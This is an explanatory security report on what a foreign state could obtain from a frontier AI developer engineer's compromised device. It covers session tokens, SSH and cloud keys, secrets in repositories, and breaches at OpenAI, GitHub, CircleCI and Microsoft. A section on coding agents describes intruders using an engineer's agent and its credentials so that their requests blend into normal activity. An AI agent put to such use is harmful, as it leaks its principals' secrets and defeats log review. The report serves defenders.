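# What a compromised engineer's device could yield against a frontier AI developer

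## Why would a state want an AI engineer's laptop or phone?

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train AI models at or near the most capable level of the day. They own things that a rival government would like to have but cannot buy. A foreign intelligence service that gets into one engineer's laptop or phone gains whatever is stored on the device and whatever the device can access elsewhere. How much this yields depends at least as much on how the employer has set up its systems as on the device itself.

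### Where a developer keeps what matters

An engineer's laptop usually holds a copy of some of the source code, notes, experiment results, downloaded documents, and saved credentials for other systems. The phone holds messages, email and contacts, and often the app that approves logins. Company email, chat, shared documents and video meetings run on servers, and staff open them through a browser or an app. The master copy of the source code is kept in a repository, a service that stores every version of every file. Engineers copy the parts they are working on to their laptops and send their changes back.

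The research clusters are further in. They are large groups of specialised chips in data centres, where staff train and test models. An engineer normally uses a laptop to send work to a cluster and read the results. Production servers, which run the finished models for customers, are separate machines, and fewer employees have a reason to log in to them directly.

A frontier AI developer's best-known asset is its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights and enough hardware can run the model. The weights are stored on clusters and production servers, and because they form a discrete digital object, a company can keep them on a limited set of guarded machines.

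Algorithmic insights are harder to contain. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the US research institute RAND, defines them as the novel techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. They include ways of designing and training a model, improving it after the main training run, and running it faster or more cheaply. Some take tens of thousands of lines of code to express, but others fit in a few sentences, and experts at RAND's workshop thought that even a transformative idea could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

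This difference in form explains much of the interest in engineers' devices. RAND's team notes that researchers' code is on developers' hard drives and in documentation and collaboration tools, that researchers share findings through many communication channels, and that much critical knowledge is only in people's heads. A thief is more likely to find insights than weights on a laptop, though what they can do with those insights depends on having the necessary chips, data and engineers.

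### Logins, tokens and keys

Most of what an engineer works with is on other machines, so the device's value depends on how it authenticates its user to them.

When an engineer opens the company's chat service in a browser, the service redirects the browser to the company's central login page. Under this arrangement, called single sign-on, one login service confirms an employee's identity to all the others, so staff do not need a separate password for each. The login service requires a password and then a second proof, such as a code, a prompt on the phone or the touch of a small physical key. This second step, called multi-factor login, exists because thieves often steal passwords.

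Once the engineer has passed both checks, the chat service issues a session token, a piece of data that the browser sends with every later request so that the engineer does not have to log in again. The token stays valid until it expires or someone cancels it, which may take hours or weeks depending on the company's settings.

A session token is usually a bearer credential, meaning it works for whoever holds a copy. It is issued after the engineer has given a password and a second proof of identity, so someone who copies it needs neither. The copy opens only what the engineer could open, and it stops working when the token expires or the company revokes it. With single sign-on, a copied token for the central login service may give access to many other services, but the company can also cut off access to all of them from one place.

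Engineers also use SSH keys, cryptographic keys that give command-line access to servers or code repositories. Each key has two matching parts. The server stores the public part, and the engineer's machine proves it has the private part by answering a mathematical challenge. If the private part is an ordinary, unprotected file, a copy works as well as the original. A cloud key lets a person or program use a company's rented computing and storage. Some cloud keys expire within minutes, but others work until someone replaces them, so a stolen long-lived key is worse than a stolen session token.

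A company can stop copied credentials from working on other machines by binding them to hardware. The secret part of each credential then stays in a security chip that does not release it. An attacker who holds only copied data gets the stored files and little access beyond them. An attacker who controls the device while its owner is logged in is in a much stronger position, because the requests come from the right machine with the right chip. How much any protection helps depends heavily on which of these attackers the company is defending against.

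### What a state can bring to bear

Security people commonly rate the strength of attackers on AI developers using RAND's scale of operational capacity, from its 2024 study on protecting model weights. Each level describes the most resources that one operation can draw on. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues apply the same scale to insights.

| Level | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Typical actors |
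|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists, untargeted attacks |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major criminal groups, industrial spies; also insiders |
| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups, many foreign intelligence agencies |
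| OC5 | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The few top priorities of the most capable states |

RAND's OC4 and OC5 categories include specialists in human sources and physical operations as well as hackers, along with state resources such as legal cover and the interception of communications networks. Insiders belong to OC3 because they start with access, even though they have far less money and skill than a criminal syndicate.

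Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that a top cyber-capable nation can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5. Copying or compromising one person's device should cost far less than a full OC4 budget, so a travelling engineer need not be anybody's top priority to be targeted by a competent team. This is an inference from the scale; RAND does not estimate the cost of such an operation.

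RAND pairs the attacker scale with five security levels, and a company at each level can probably stop attackers of the same number. On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level three, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (Mercer, 2026). The rating came from two people familiar with the matter and concerns the protection of model weights, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). A company at that level can keep out criminal syndicates but cannot reliably stop skilled hackers working for a government.

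In RAND's scheme, each security level for insights includes the measures for weights at the same level and adds more, so a developer that falls short of level four for its weights also falls short of level four for its insights.

### Why travel matters

RAND's team lists 44 attack vectors, which are individual techniques that an attacker might chain together. "Physical access to devices in other locations" is listed separately from direct physical access and from the removal of devices and storage. The team listed a vector separately only if it called for different security measures from the others, and guards and turnstiles at headquarters don't protect a laptop in a hotel room.

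The study links this vector, along with shoulder surfing (reading a screen from behind its user), to AI researchers now working in coworking spaces, at home, at conferences and on the road, where physical security is inherently weaker than in a controlled building. The measures it associates with the two highest security levels include restricting researchers' travel and communication. The team acknowledges that such measures would reshape how a company operates.

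A state also gains an advantage when an engineer travels there. The state resources in RAND's description of OC4, legal cover and access to communications networks, are strongest on the state's own territory. A visiting engineer may have to hand over a device at the border, connect through local networks and leave equipment in a room that other people have keys to. The host can exploit any of these without remotely breaking into the employer's network.

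Travel exposes the engineer as well as the device. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) quotes Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, as saying that an approach rarely begins with a request for secrets. It may start at a conference, over drinks or with a business introduction. An engineer's contacts and calendar would help an intelligence service decide whom to approach next and under what pretext, so even a device with no code on it has some value.

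### Signs of interest in autumn 2026

On 13 October 2026 US prosecutors announced a charge against Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi national who had been an engineer at OpenAI since July 2025. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), staff found a recorder on 30 September, plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Prosecutors allege that he hid it to record confidential discussions. Meetings in that room often covered proprietary research, product plans and unpublished technical progress, and he had no authority to attend them.

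According to The Hacker News' *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Detained in Spy Device Case as Saudi Royal Contacts Emerge* (2026), prosecutors have also alleged that he was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who was trying to recruit him for an AI initiative. They allege that he used one of OpenAI's internal AI agents to find out which meeting rooms the company's leaders used. If so, an intruder on an employee's laptop might be able to use such an agent to get similar information.

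State involvement in the alleged bugging has not been proven. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to one count of secretly recording private conversations, and his trial is due to start on 20 January 2027, according to The Next Web's *Former OpenAI engineer accused of planting a bug faces trial in January* (2026). OpenAI has reported no evidence of stolen source code or customer records. His lawyers argue that he bought his family's one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia more than two weeks before he allegedly planted the bug, for a stay during his paternity leave, according to Ortutay and Marcelo's *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly* (2026).

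In November a judge ordered Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond, saying "there is no spy story that we are talking about right now" (Deccan Chronicle, *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case*, 2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), the defence motion stated that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence of trade-secret theft or of work as a Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that their investigation was not complete. The equipment does not look like a state's either. In *OpenAI's Kazoo-Grade Spying Incident*, Uren (2026) identifies the recorder as a $13.90 hobbyist circuit board wrapped in toilet paper and calls the attempt almost comically amateur.

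The companies' hiring is steadier evidence that they take state espionage seriously. Anthropic hired nine people for counterintelligence work in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026 up to mid-November, according to workforce data that Ma cites. OpenAI went from nine in 2025 to 22 in 2026. Some of that rise must reflect the companies' general growth, and hiring reflects what a company fears, which may differ from what has happened to it. On 24 November the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recruited from the CIA and that Anthropic had hired from US intelligence to monitor its own staff. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises that report and quotes the filing Anthropic made before its November share offering, in which the company told investors that it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" and warned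 that state-backed actors could put pressure on staff after they join.

All of this concerns people inside a company or trying to get in, as does an older case. In March 2024 the US Department of Justice announced an indictment accusing a Google employee of moving AI trade secrets from the company's network to a personal account while secretly affiliated with Chinese companies. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public case of a state taking secrets from a frontier AI developer through a travelling employee's laptop or phone. Attackers have compromised employees' devices at OpenAI and at GitHub, the code-hosting company, so the risk to devices is documented. The evidence that travel poses a risk is RAND's expert judgment and what states are equipped to do.

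The lack of a publicly known case is weak evidence of safety. If an intelligence service copies a laptop and puts it back, the owner has nothing to report, and a company that did find out might see no reason to announce it. Criminal cases tend to surface when a suspect is within reach of arrest, so they are more likely to involve insiders than foreign officers working from their own country.

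## What does an engineer's laptop hold, and what can be reached from it?

No public case exists to measure from, so an estimate of what an intruder could gain has to start from the laptop itself. Once an intruder copies the disk, the developer cannot take the copy back. Access to data stored elsewhere lasts only until a credential expires or someone cancels it, and each use goes through servers whose logs may show it. The disk also holds saved credentials, so copying it can give an intruder both the files and the access.

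### What is on the disk

Code usually takes up the most room on an engineer's laptop. Copying a repository normally brings its full history as well as the current files, including old versions, abandoned experiments and colleagues' notes on each change. A typical engineer copies only a few repositories, which limits how much code a compromised laptop exposes, but this doesn't help a company that keeps all its code in one large repository unless it lets staff copy only parts of it.

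Engineers' laptops also hold to-do lists, experiment plans, tables of results and half-finished write-ups. Browsers, mail programs and document editors automatically save copies of recent material so that it opens quickly or works offline. People read more than they write, so these copies can cover colleagues' projects that the engineer never worked on. If an important insight can be as short as RAND's experts thought, a cached design memo may be more useful to an attacker than the code on the same laptop.

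The disk also holds the address book, the calendar, saved keys and tokens, and the records that AI coding agents leave. Disk encryption protects all of this while the laptop is switched off, but does much less once the owner has logged in.

### What only a login opens

Servers hold more information than the laptop does. A laptop may show the last few weeks of a chat channel, while the chat service has every message since the company began using it. Servers also hold shared documents, the dashboards that display training runs, and repositories the engineer can read but never copied. From a laptop with cluster access, an engineer can also start jobs and read any files the account has permission to read. Model weights normally have separate permissions.

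How many documents an attacker could reach depends on the employer's permissions. If any researcher can read any document, one login opens nearly the whole archive. If access is granted by project, it opens the engineer's own project and whatever the engineer has gained access to in others.

An intruder with a copied token also has to find and download the material before the token stops working, and a security team can notice a sudden bulk download.

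### How long each credential lasts

The table gives typical lifetimes. Its repository limits come from GitHub and its cloud limits from AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business. A frontier AI developer may use other providers or set stricter limits.

| Credential | What it opens | How long it lasts | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser session token | Chat, mail, documents and other services the user has logged in to | Hours to weeks, by company setting | Expiry, or an administrator ending the session |
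| Repository token the user creates | Code the user can read, often with the right to change it | Up to a year, or no expiry | The user deletes it, or a year passes without use |
| Repository token issued through an app | Code that both the user and the app may reach | 8 hours, renewable for 6 months | Expiry, or the user withdrawing the app's permission |
| SSH key for repositories | Reading and changing code | No expiry | The user deletes it, or a year passes without use |
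| SSH key for servers | A command line on those machines | Often no expiry | An administrator removes the matching public key |
| Temporary cloud credential | Whatever cloud storage and computing its role allows | 15 minutes to 36 hours | Expiry, or a change to the role's permissions |
| Long-lived cloud key | Whatever its account allows | No expiry | Someone deactivates it |

**Session tokens** are usually the quickest way into chat and documents. Their short life may not limit a thief's access, because many services issue a short-lived access token together with a refresh token, which the device exchanges for a new access token when the old one expires. GitHub's app refresh tokens, for example, last six months, and anyone who copies both tokens can keep renewing them until someone cancels them.

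**Repository tokens and SSH keys** are harder for an employer to keep track of. According to GitHub, an organisation's owners cannot directly see the older type of personal token that their staff create. They can ban these tokens and, if they require single sign-on, can also revoke a particular token's or SSH key's access to the company's code without waiting for the employee to delete it.

Revoking a credential may not revoke others created with it. For example, when an organisation's owner revokes one of GitHub's newer, more limited tokens, any SSH key created with that token still works.

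In a serious incident, large GitHub customers that use single sign-on can cut off all user credentials at once. GitHub warns that this is likely to break automated systems and that repairs could take months, so a security team that suspects one laptop is compromised but cannot prove it has a strong reason not to do this. The cut-off also does not cover deploy keys, which belong to a repository rather than a person, so the team would have to deal with any copied deploy keys separately.

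**Cloud keys** vary widely in how long they last. An engineer who reaches AWS through single sign-on gets credentials that last one hour by default and at most 12, according to AWS. Cancelling them early takes more than one step. Administrators must also change the permissions of the user or role behind a compromised credential, according to AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials*. AWS's *Use a Deny policy to revoke active user permissions* explains that shutting a person out completely may require ending the login session, removing the person's access and blocking the roles already in use.

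Long-lived cloud keys do not expire automatically, and companies have been slow to get rid of them. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security*, from a firm that sells cloud monitoring, found that 30% of AWS user accounts had an access key more than three years old in 2026, up from 20% in 2023. Many of those keys belong to programs rather than people, and a well-run AI developer should do better than the average. Still, the trend suggests that an old key on an engineer's machine could easily still work.

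### How one credential leads to the next

A token for the code repositories directly gives an intruder only source code, but that code often contains credentials for other systems, because programmers write keys into scripts that need to reach a database or a cloud account. it-daily's *Shai-Hulud Worm Scans 469 Locations for Credentials* describes the usual sequence, in which a token on a developer's machine gives access to source code, and the code contains cloud credentials that give access to infrastructure.

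Cancelling the key is the only step that helps much, because deleting it from the current version of a file leaves it in the repository's history.

The best measurements come from GitGuardian, a firm that sells tools for finding exposed credentials, which the industry calls secrets. *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that 32.2% of the internal repositories the firm monitored in 2025 contained at least one secret, compared with 5.6% of public ones. GitGuardian attributes the difference to programmers taking less care when they think outsiders will never see the code.

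If an engineer has five internal repositories, and each independently has a 32.2% chance of containing a secret, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.678⁵, or roughly 86%. Many of those secrets will no longer work. The nearest available figure for how many still do is from GitGuardian, which found that 12% of 57,000 secrets on code servers that companies had accidentally left open to the internet were valid. If every affected repository held exactly one secret, with a 12% chance of working, five repositories would yield a working secret about 18% of the time and twenty repositories about 55% of the time.

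These figures are only illustrative. Affected repositories often hold several secrets, which would raise them. A developer that scans its own code and cancels any secrets it finds would have much lower numbers. The internal repositories belong to organisations that use GitGuardian's monitoring, and they may not be typical.

Chat and ticketing systems can also expose credentials. Of the incidents GitGuardian recorded in 2025, 28% arose entirely outside code, in tools such as Slack and Jira, and only 4% involved the same secret in both places. GitGuardian rated 56.7% of the incidents found only in those tools as critical, compared with 43.7% of those found only in code. People paste keys into messages when something has broken and a colleague needs access quickly, so those keys tend to be for important systems. An intruder with a chat session but no access to code may still find a way into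 other systems by searching old messages.

The time a person needed to read each credential, work out what it was for and try it used to limit how far an intruder could get. GitGuardian describes ChainDrop, a 2026 worm that tests each stolen credential immediately and uses it to spread, all within seconds. The worm targeted the right to publish software packages, and a state attacking an AI developer would want to move more quietly. Still, a security team that waits for the engineer to report a problem before revoking all their credentials may act too late.

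How far an attacker can get depends on what each key allows. A key leads no further if it has expired, if it opens only a test system, or if the system behind it refuses connections from unknown machines.

### What GitGuardian found on 6,943 compromised machines

In November 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud 2 gave researchers a rare chance to look inside large numbers of developers' machines. It spread through npm, a public library of JavaScript packages, and ran when a developer or an automated system installed an infected package. It then searched the machine for secrets and published them in public GitHub repositories.

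GitGuardian analysed 20,649 of those repositories. The worm's search had flagged about 339,000 different strings as secrets, most of them false alarms. GitGuardian filtered these with its own detection software, searched the captured machine settings again, and tested the credentials where it could. It found 33,185 unique secrets from 6,943 machines, of which at least 3,760 still worked. More had probably worked when they were stolen, since many owners seem to have cancelled theirs before the tests.

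That is about one working secret for every two machines. This looks low next to GitGuardian's most quoted finding, that 44% of the machines held more than 10 secrets, because the two figures measure different things. GitGuardian reached 33,185 by counting each distinct secret once across the whole collection. It also counted every place where a secret turned up, for a total of 294,842 occurrences. Each live secret appeared in about eight places on average.

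The 44% figure comes from a chart that groups machines by number of secrets. Even if every machine had the smallest number its group allows, the total would be 125,750, nearly four times the number of unique secrets, so the chart must count some secrets more than once. Either it counts every copy on a machine, or it counts distinct secrets per machine and the same ones appear on many machines, as they would on build servers that belong to one company. In the first case, a machine with "more than 10 secrets" might have only two, each saved in several places. Extra copies make a credential easier for a thief to find but don't give access to anything more.

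GitGuardian's written report gives the share of machines above 10 as about 30%, but the chart on its website shows 44% above 10 and about 30% above 20.

Several limits apply to anyone using these numbers for an AI engineer's laptop:

- GitGuardian classed 59% of the machines as build servers, which automatically assemble and test software, so only about 2,850 were personal computers. Wiz's *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Aftermath*, from a cloud security firm, covers a different set of about 24,000 files that the worm captured, half of them unique. Developers' machines accounted for 23% of the files, according to IBTimes UK's *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Credential Leak Hits Zapier, PostHog and Postman*.
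- The victims were not AI laboratories as a group. Entro's *Banks, Governments, Fortune 500 Tech* traced the stolen data to 1,195 organisations, including major banks and governments.
- GitHub tokens dominate the list of working secrets partly because of how the worm operated. It needed a valid GitHub token to publish its haul, and when a victim had none it borrowed one stolen from somebody else.
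- GitGuardian sells secret detection and benefits when the problem looks large.

Other features of the attack lowered the numbers. The worm's tool for collecting cloud credentials almost always returned nothing, which GitGuardian thinks was due to a malfunction or a lack of access. The worm also did not search the places where coding agents keep their records. By August 2026, a newer member of the same family was searching 469 kinds of location, according to GitGuardian.

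A more recent GitGuardian sample of developers' machines only gives a much higher figure, an average of 150 secrets. Help Net Security's *Attackers already know the secrets are on your developers’ machines. Do you?* reports that 38% of the unique secrets were private keys, a category that includes SSH keys. Another 22% were credentials for cloud accounts, login services and the vaults where companies store other secrets. The article gives no sample size and cautions against treating the average as typical of all developers.

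Even if most of the keys on a machine no longer work or unlock little of value, one working credential for a login service or vault would outweigh them.

### What coding agents add

A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, is an AI system that reads and edits code and runs commands on a developer's behalf. An attacker who compromises a laptop with a coding agent on it also gets the agent's own credentials, the permissions the engineer has given it, and a written record of the work.

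**Credentials.** An AI agent has to log in to its provider, and the saved sign-in data can include access and refresh tokens. *Blacklight* (2026), from the security firm SpecterOps, notes that a valid access token may let its holder impersonate the user's agent session. Agents also need credentials for the tools they connect to. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source connectors between agents and outside services, which found that 88% needed credentials and 53% relied on fixed keys or personal tokens. Only 8.5% used OAuth, a standard way of granting limited access without handing over a permanent key.

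An agent is useful because the engineer has given it permission to read the repositories, run commands and query internal tools. An intruder who controls the engineer's machine may be able to use the agent for the same purposes, much as Alfozan allegedly did with his own access at OpenAI. The intruder could make requests in plain language without having to learn how the company's systems are organised.

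*Agent Authenticator* identifies two weaknesses that make this worse. Agents often hold credentials that allow far more than the task needs, and services cannot tell an agent's actions from those of the person it works for. If a company checked its logs after an engineer's trip, an intruder's requests through the agent could look much like the engineer's ordinary work.

**Saved conversations.** Anthropic's *Data usage* documentation states that Claude Code stores transcripts on the user's machine in plain text so that users can resume a session. It keeps them for 30 days by default, though a company can change the period. The transcripts can contain the engineer's instructions, pieces of code, command output and the agent's explanations. If a researcher is working on an unpublished training method, the transcripts could record why the team tried something and what failed, in more detail than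 a repository, which rarely explains so much.

Khan and K S (2026), in *Soei*, examined 45 agent sessions by one developer between April and October 2026, which had accumulated 76 megabytes of transcripts. Strings that looked like credentials appeared in 1,326 records across 16 of the sessions. Repetition inflates that total, because the records that the software matched with high confidence contained only five different tokens.

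Only 44 of the records were the developer's own prompts. The other 1,282 were the agent's messages and the commands it passed to its tools, because agents repeat secrets they have seen. The study covers one person at Intel using one product, and Khan and K S present it as a pilot, so its rates can't be assumed to hold at an AI laboratory.

Two other studies found ways a key can end up in an agent's transcript without the engineer pasting it into a conversation. *SlotGuard* (2026) describes a routine debugging command that listed running programs, including one with a key for an AI service in its launch instructions. The key was then saved in the transcript. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) catalogued 1,371 credential leaks in 437 add-ons for agents, and 73.5% of them came through logs and other output, much of which the agent can read.

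Companies can move some of this off the laptop. When an engineer uses Claude Code through the web, the agent works on a remote machine that Anthropic manages, and the engineer's GitHub credentials never enter the agent's workspace. Someone who copied the laptop's disk would then find less, but anyone who could log in as the engineer could still get into the session while that login lasted.

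## What have attackers obtained from compromised engineers' devices?

Four breaches show what intruders have taken once they controlled a machine. OpenAI and GitHub disclosed theirs in May 2026, CircleCI in January 2023, and Microsoft in July 2023. OpenAI and GitHub did not say what jobs the affected employees held, but both infections came through tools that programmers use. Officials have linked only the Microsoft intruders to a state. That case is also the hardest to reconstruct.

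### OpenAI: two devices and a set of signing certificates

On 13 May 2026 OpenAI disclosed that malware had run on two employees' devices. The malware came through TanStack, a common open-source library on npm that attackers had tampered with in a campaign called Mini Shai-Hulud. The same tampering affected the French AI developer Mistral AI and the software firm Grafana Labs, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Internal Repositories Breached via Malicious Nx Console VS Code Extension* (2026).

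The malware used the two employees' devices to reach some of the internal code repositories they had access to. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) describes these as a "limited subset" and does not give a number. The malware searched the repositories for credentials and sent some out. OpenAI's investigators, who included an outside forensics firm, concluded that it took no other information or code. They found no sign that anyone had used the credentials or returned to take more.

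Those repositories also held the signing certificates for OpenAI's apps. A signing certificate lets an operating system check that a program comes from the company named on it, so a thief could use a stolen one to pass off a fake ChatGPT app as genuine. OpenAI found no malicious software signed in its name but replaced the certificates as a precaution.

OpenAI's statement gives no date for the infection or for its discovery, so nobody outside the company can work out how long the malware ran.

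OpenAI first isolated the two devices, cancelled login sessions, replaced every credential in the affected repositories and temporarily restricted the release of new code. Replacing the certificates took longer because every Mac user had to update OpenAI's apps by 12 June. Cancelling the old certificate at once could have stopped people from installing the genuine apps, so OpenAI left it valid for another month and relied on notarization, a separate check by Apple, to block fake ones.

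After an earlier incident with another package, Axios, OpenAI had begun rolling out settings that would have stopped the download, but the two devices had not yet received them.

The attackers probably obtained so little because this malware was built to look for credentials. It ran with the access of two people who could open the code, and an intruder who wanted to know how OpenAI builds its systems could have used that access to copy the code. What was taken is therefore a minimum estimate of what those two devices could have yielded.

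### GitHub: one device and about 3,800 repositories

The GitHub breach came out of the same wave of attacks. Attackers got into the machine of an Nx Console developer and published a poisoned version of the tool, which is an add-on for the code editor VS Code. According to Security Boulevard's *GitHub Internal Repositories Breached via Malicious Nx Console VS Code Extension* (2026), the poisoned version was on the official marketplace for 18 minutes on 18 May 2026, from 12:30 to 12:48 UTC. Editors can update add-ons automatically, so a developer could have received it without doing anything. One of the machines it reached belonged to a GitHub employee.

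The attackers took roughly 3,800 of GitHub's internal repositories from that device. GitHub's *Investigation update* (2026) calls the attackers' own figure "directionally consistent" with the company's findings. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Security incident impacting GitHub internal repositories* (2026) reports that the stolen data included proprietary source code and internal configuration data. Some repositories also contained information from customers, such as excerpts of support conversations.

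GitHub has not explained how the attackers got from one device to 3,800 repositories. Few people would keep that many on a laptop, so the attackers probably downloaded most of them from GitHub's servers with the employee's credentials. They may also have found keys in the first repositories that gave them access to others.

GitHub detected the compromise on the same day, Monday 18 May, less than 19 hours after the poisoned add-on appeared, even if "Monday" means Californian time. That was quick compared with the other cases, but the attackers still got the code.

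On the Tuesday, a criminal group called TeamPCP claimed on an underground forum that it had 4,000 repositories and asked for at least $50,000. It threatened to publish everything for free if nobody made an offer, according to ITPro's *GitHub internal repositories exfiltrated via malicious VS Code extension*. GitHub confirmed the theft about five hours after the group's claim, according to SecurityWeek. GitHub clearly knew about the infected device on Monday, but it may not have known the size of the theft until TeamPCP posted.

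GitHub replaced its most important secrets on Monday and Tuesday. On 26 May it announced a new signing key for GitHub Enterprise Server, the version of GitHub that customers run on their own machines. Those customers' administrators had to install the matching public key, or future updates would fail. The Canadian agency advised any organisation that had installed the poisoned add-on to replace the cloud, GitHub and npm credentials exposed on its developers' machines between 11 and 20 May.

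GitHub also told Enterprise Server customers to prepare for more frequent security updates over the following months. It gave no reason, but a likely one is that outsiders can now search the stolen code for flaws.

### CircleCI: a copied login session

CircleCI automatically builds and tests other companies' software. This requires access to their systems, so customers store keys and tokens with CircleCI. An intruder who gets far enough into CircleCI can therefore collect credentials for many other companies' systems.

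The account that CircleCI (2023) published after the breach is the most precise of the four about timing.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 16 December 2022 | Malware infects an engineer's laptop |
| 19 December | The intruder explores CircleCI's systems |
| 22 December | The intruder takes customer data; last recorded activity |
| 29 December | A customer reports suspicious use of its GitHub access |
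| 31 December | CircleCI starts replacing customers' GitHub tokens |
| 4 January 2023 | CircleCI establishes the way in and the extent of the breach, and shuts off the engineer's access |

Malware on a CircleCI engineer's device copied a login session that had already passed two-factor authentication. The intruder then used the session from another location to impersonate the engineer. CircleCI's antivirus software did not detect the malware.

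The CircleCI engineer's job included creating access tokens for production systems, so the intruder could get into databases that held customers' keys and tokens. The company had encrypted this data in storage, but the intruder extracted the encryption keys from a running program.

The theft ended six days after the infection. CircleCI got its first warning, from a customer, 13 days after the infection and found the cause after 19. It closed the engineer's account 13 days after the intruder's last recorded visit.

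CircleCI started its repair with the engineer's account. Two hours later it removed production access from nearly all its staff, and by that evening it had replaced every production machine the intruder might have touched. Over the next three days it cancelled or replaced several kinds of customer token. The GitHub tokens alone took just over a week, from 31 December to 7 January, even though GitHub agreed to speed up the process.

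Customers had to do much of the remaining work after the breach, which began with one infected laptop. CircleCI told all of them to replace every secret they had stored with it. The UK Ministry of Justice was one of those customers, and its *Incident on 2023-01-05* (2023) records a repair time of 673 elapsed hours, or about four weeks, for its cloud platform.

When CircleCI published its account, fewer than five customers had reported break-ins to other systems. CircleCI said it had no way to know whether anyone had used the stolen keys, because they would be used on other companies' systems.

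### Microsoft: an engineer's device and a stolen signing key

Storm-0558 is Microsoft's name for a hacking group with ties to the Chinese government. In May and June 2023, the group read email from 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. Microsoft first publicly estimated that about 25 organisations were affected, according to TechTarget's *How Storm-0558 hackers stole an MSA key from Microsoft*. The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), for which a panel of US officials and industry experts interviewed 20 organisations.

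The engineer in this case worked for Affirmed Networks, a company specialising in 5G and advanced networking that Microsoft bought in April 2020. Microsoft told the Board it believes Storm-0558 compromised the engineer's device before the purchase, because of the engineer's expertise. Microsoft then gave the engineer corporate credentials, and the compromised device connected to its network. The group captured an authentication token and replayed it to log in as the engineer.

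The group was in Microsoft's corporate network between April and August 2021. If Microsoft is right about the infection, the group had waited about a year for the device to become this useful. The group read internal documents, and Microsoft thinks it was looking for information on how the company manages its cloud and checks users' identities. Microsoft declined to tell TechTarget what else the engineer's account could reach.

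Two years later the group had a Microsoft signing key. A login service uses a signing key to mark its tokens as genuine, so anyone with the key can make tokens for any account it covers. The key dated from 2016, and Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021. It should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's checks meant that tokens signed with it could also open business and government mail. According to the Board, that gave the group access to essentially any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service.

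The group used only a small part of this access. It read the emails of Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, the US ambassador to China and a congressman who sits on the House Armed Services Committee, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Microsoft believes the group chose its targets selectively and weighed what it could learn against the risk of discovery.

The State Department noticed the intrusion first, on 15 June 2023. Its security team had written its own alert for unusual access to mailboxes, using a detailed log that Microsoft supplied at the time only to customers on a premium plan. The earliest known access was on 15 May, but the intrusion may have begun earlier, because that date came from logs that Microsoft kept for only 30 days.

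Microsoft disabled the key, replaced others and fixed the flaw between 24 June and 3 July, but the investigation took longer. British officials spent their first two days collecting victims' devices because Microsoft's initial advice wrongly suggested that the group was stealing tokens from them. Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses about how the group had obtained the key, and nine months after the discovery it was still working through them.

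### What nobody established about the key

Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (September 2023) describes how the engineer's account could have given the attackers the key. According to the report, a system that signed tokens crashed in April 2021, and the saved snapshot of the program's memory, called a crash dump, mistakenly included the key. Staff moved the crash dump from an isolated network to one connected to the internet, where the engineer's account could open it. Microsoft had no logs of the theft because it had not kept them long enough.

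In March 2024 Microsoft added a correction, saying it had not found a crash dump containing the key. It still considered theft through the engineer's account the leading hypothesis. The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that Microsoft did not know how or when the group had obtained the key. Microsoft had no direct evidence connecting the 2021 intrusion with the 2023 one. It linked them because it knew of no other Storm-0558 intrusion into its network.

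The parts of the story therefore deserve different amounts of confidence:

- The group forged tokens with the 2016 key and read the mail. The investigators agree on this.
- In 2021 the group entered Microsoft's corporate network with a token captured from the engineer. This is what Microsoft told the Board.
- The device was already compromised before the purchase. Microsoft believes this.
- The engineer's account led to the key. This is a hypothesis, and neither Microsoft nor the Board found evidence that confirms it.

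The case safely supports an estimate that one compromised device can yield months of access to a large company's internal network and documents. The signing key shows how bad the outcome could be, but it isn't known to have come from a laptop.

### The four cases compared

| | OpenAI | GitHub | CircleCI | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Devices** | Two | One | One | One, from a company Microsoft bought |
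| **What they opened** | Some internal repositories | About 3,800 internal repositories | Production databases | Corporate network and internal documents |
| **What the attackers took** | Some credentials; perhaps signing certificates | Source code, configuration data, some customer information | Customers' keys and tokens | Identity-related data; perhaps the signing key |
| **Time to notice** | Not published | Less than a day | 13 days to a warning, 19 to the cause | About a year or more for the device; a month for the email theft |
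| **Who noticed** | Not published | GitHub | A customer | A customer, the US State Department |
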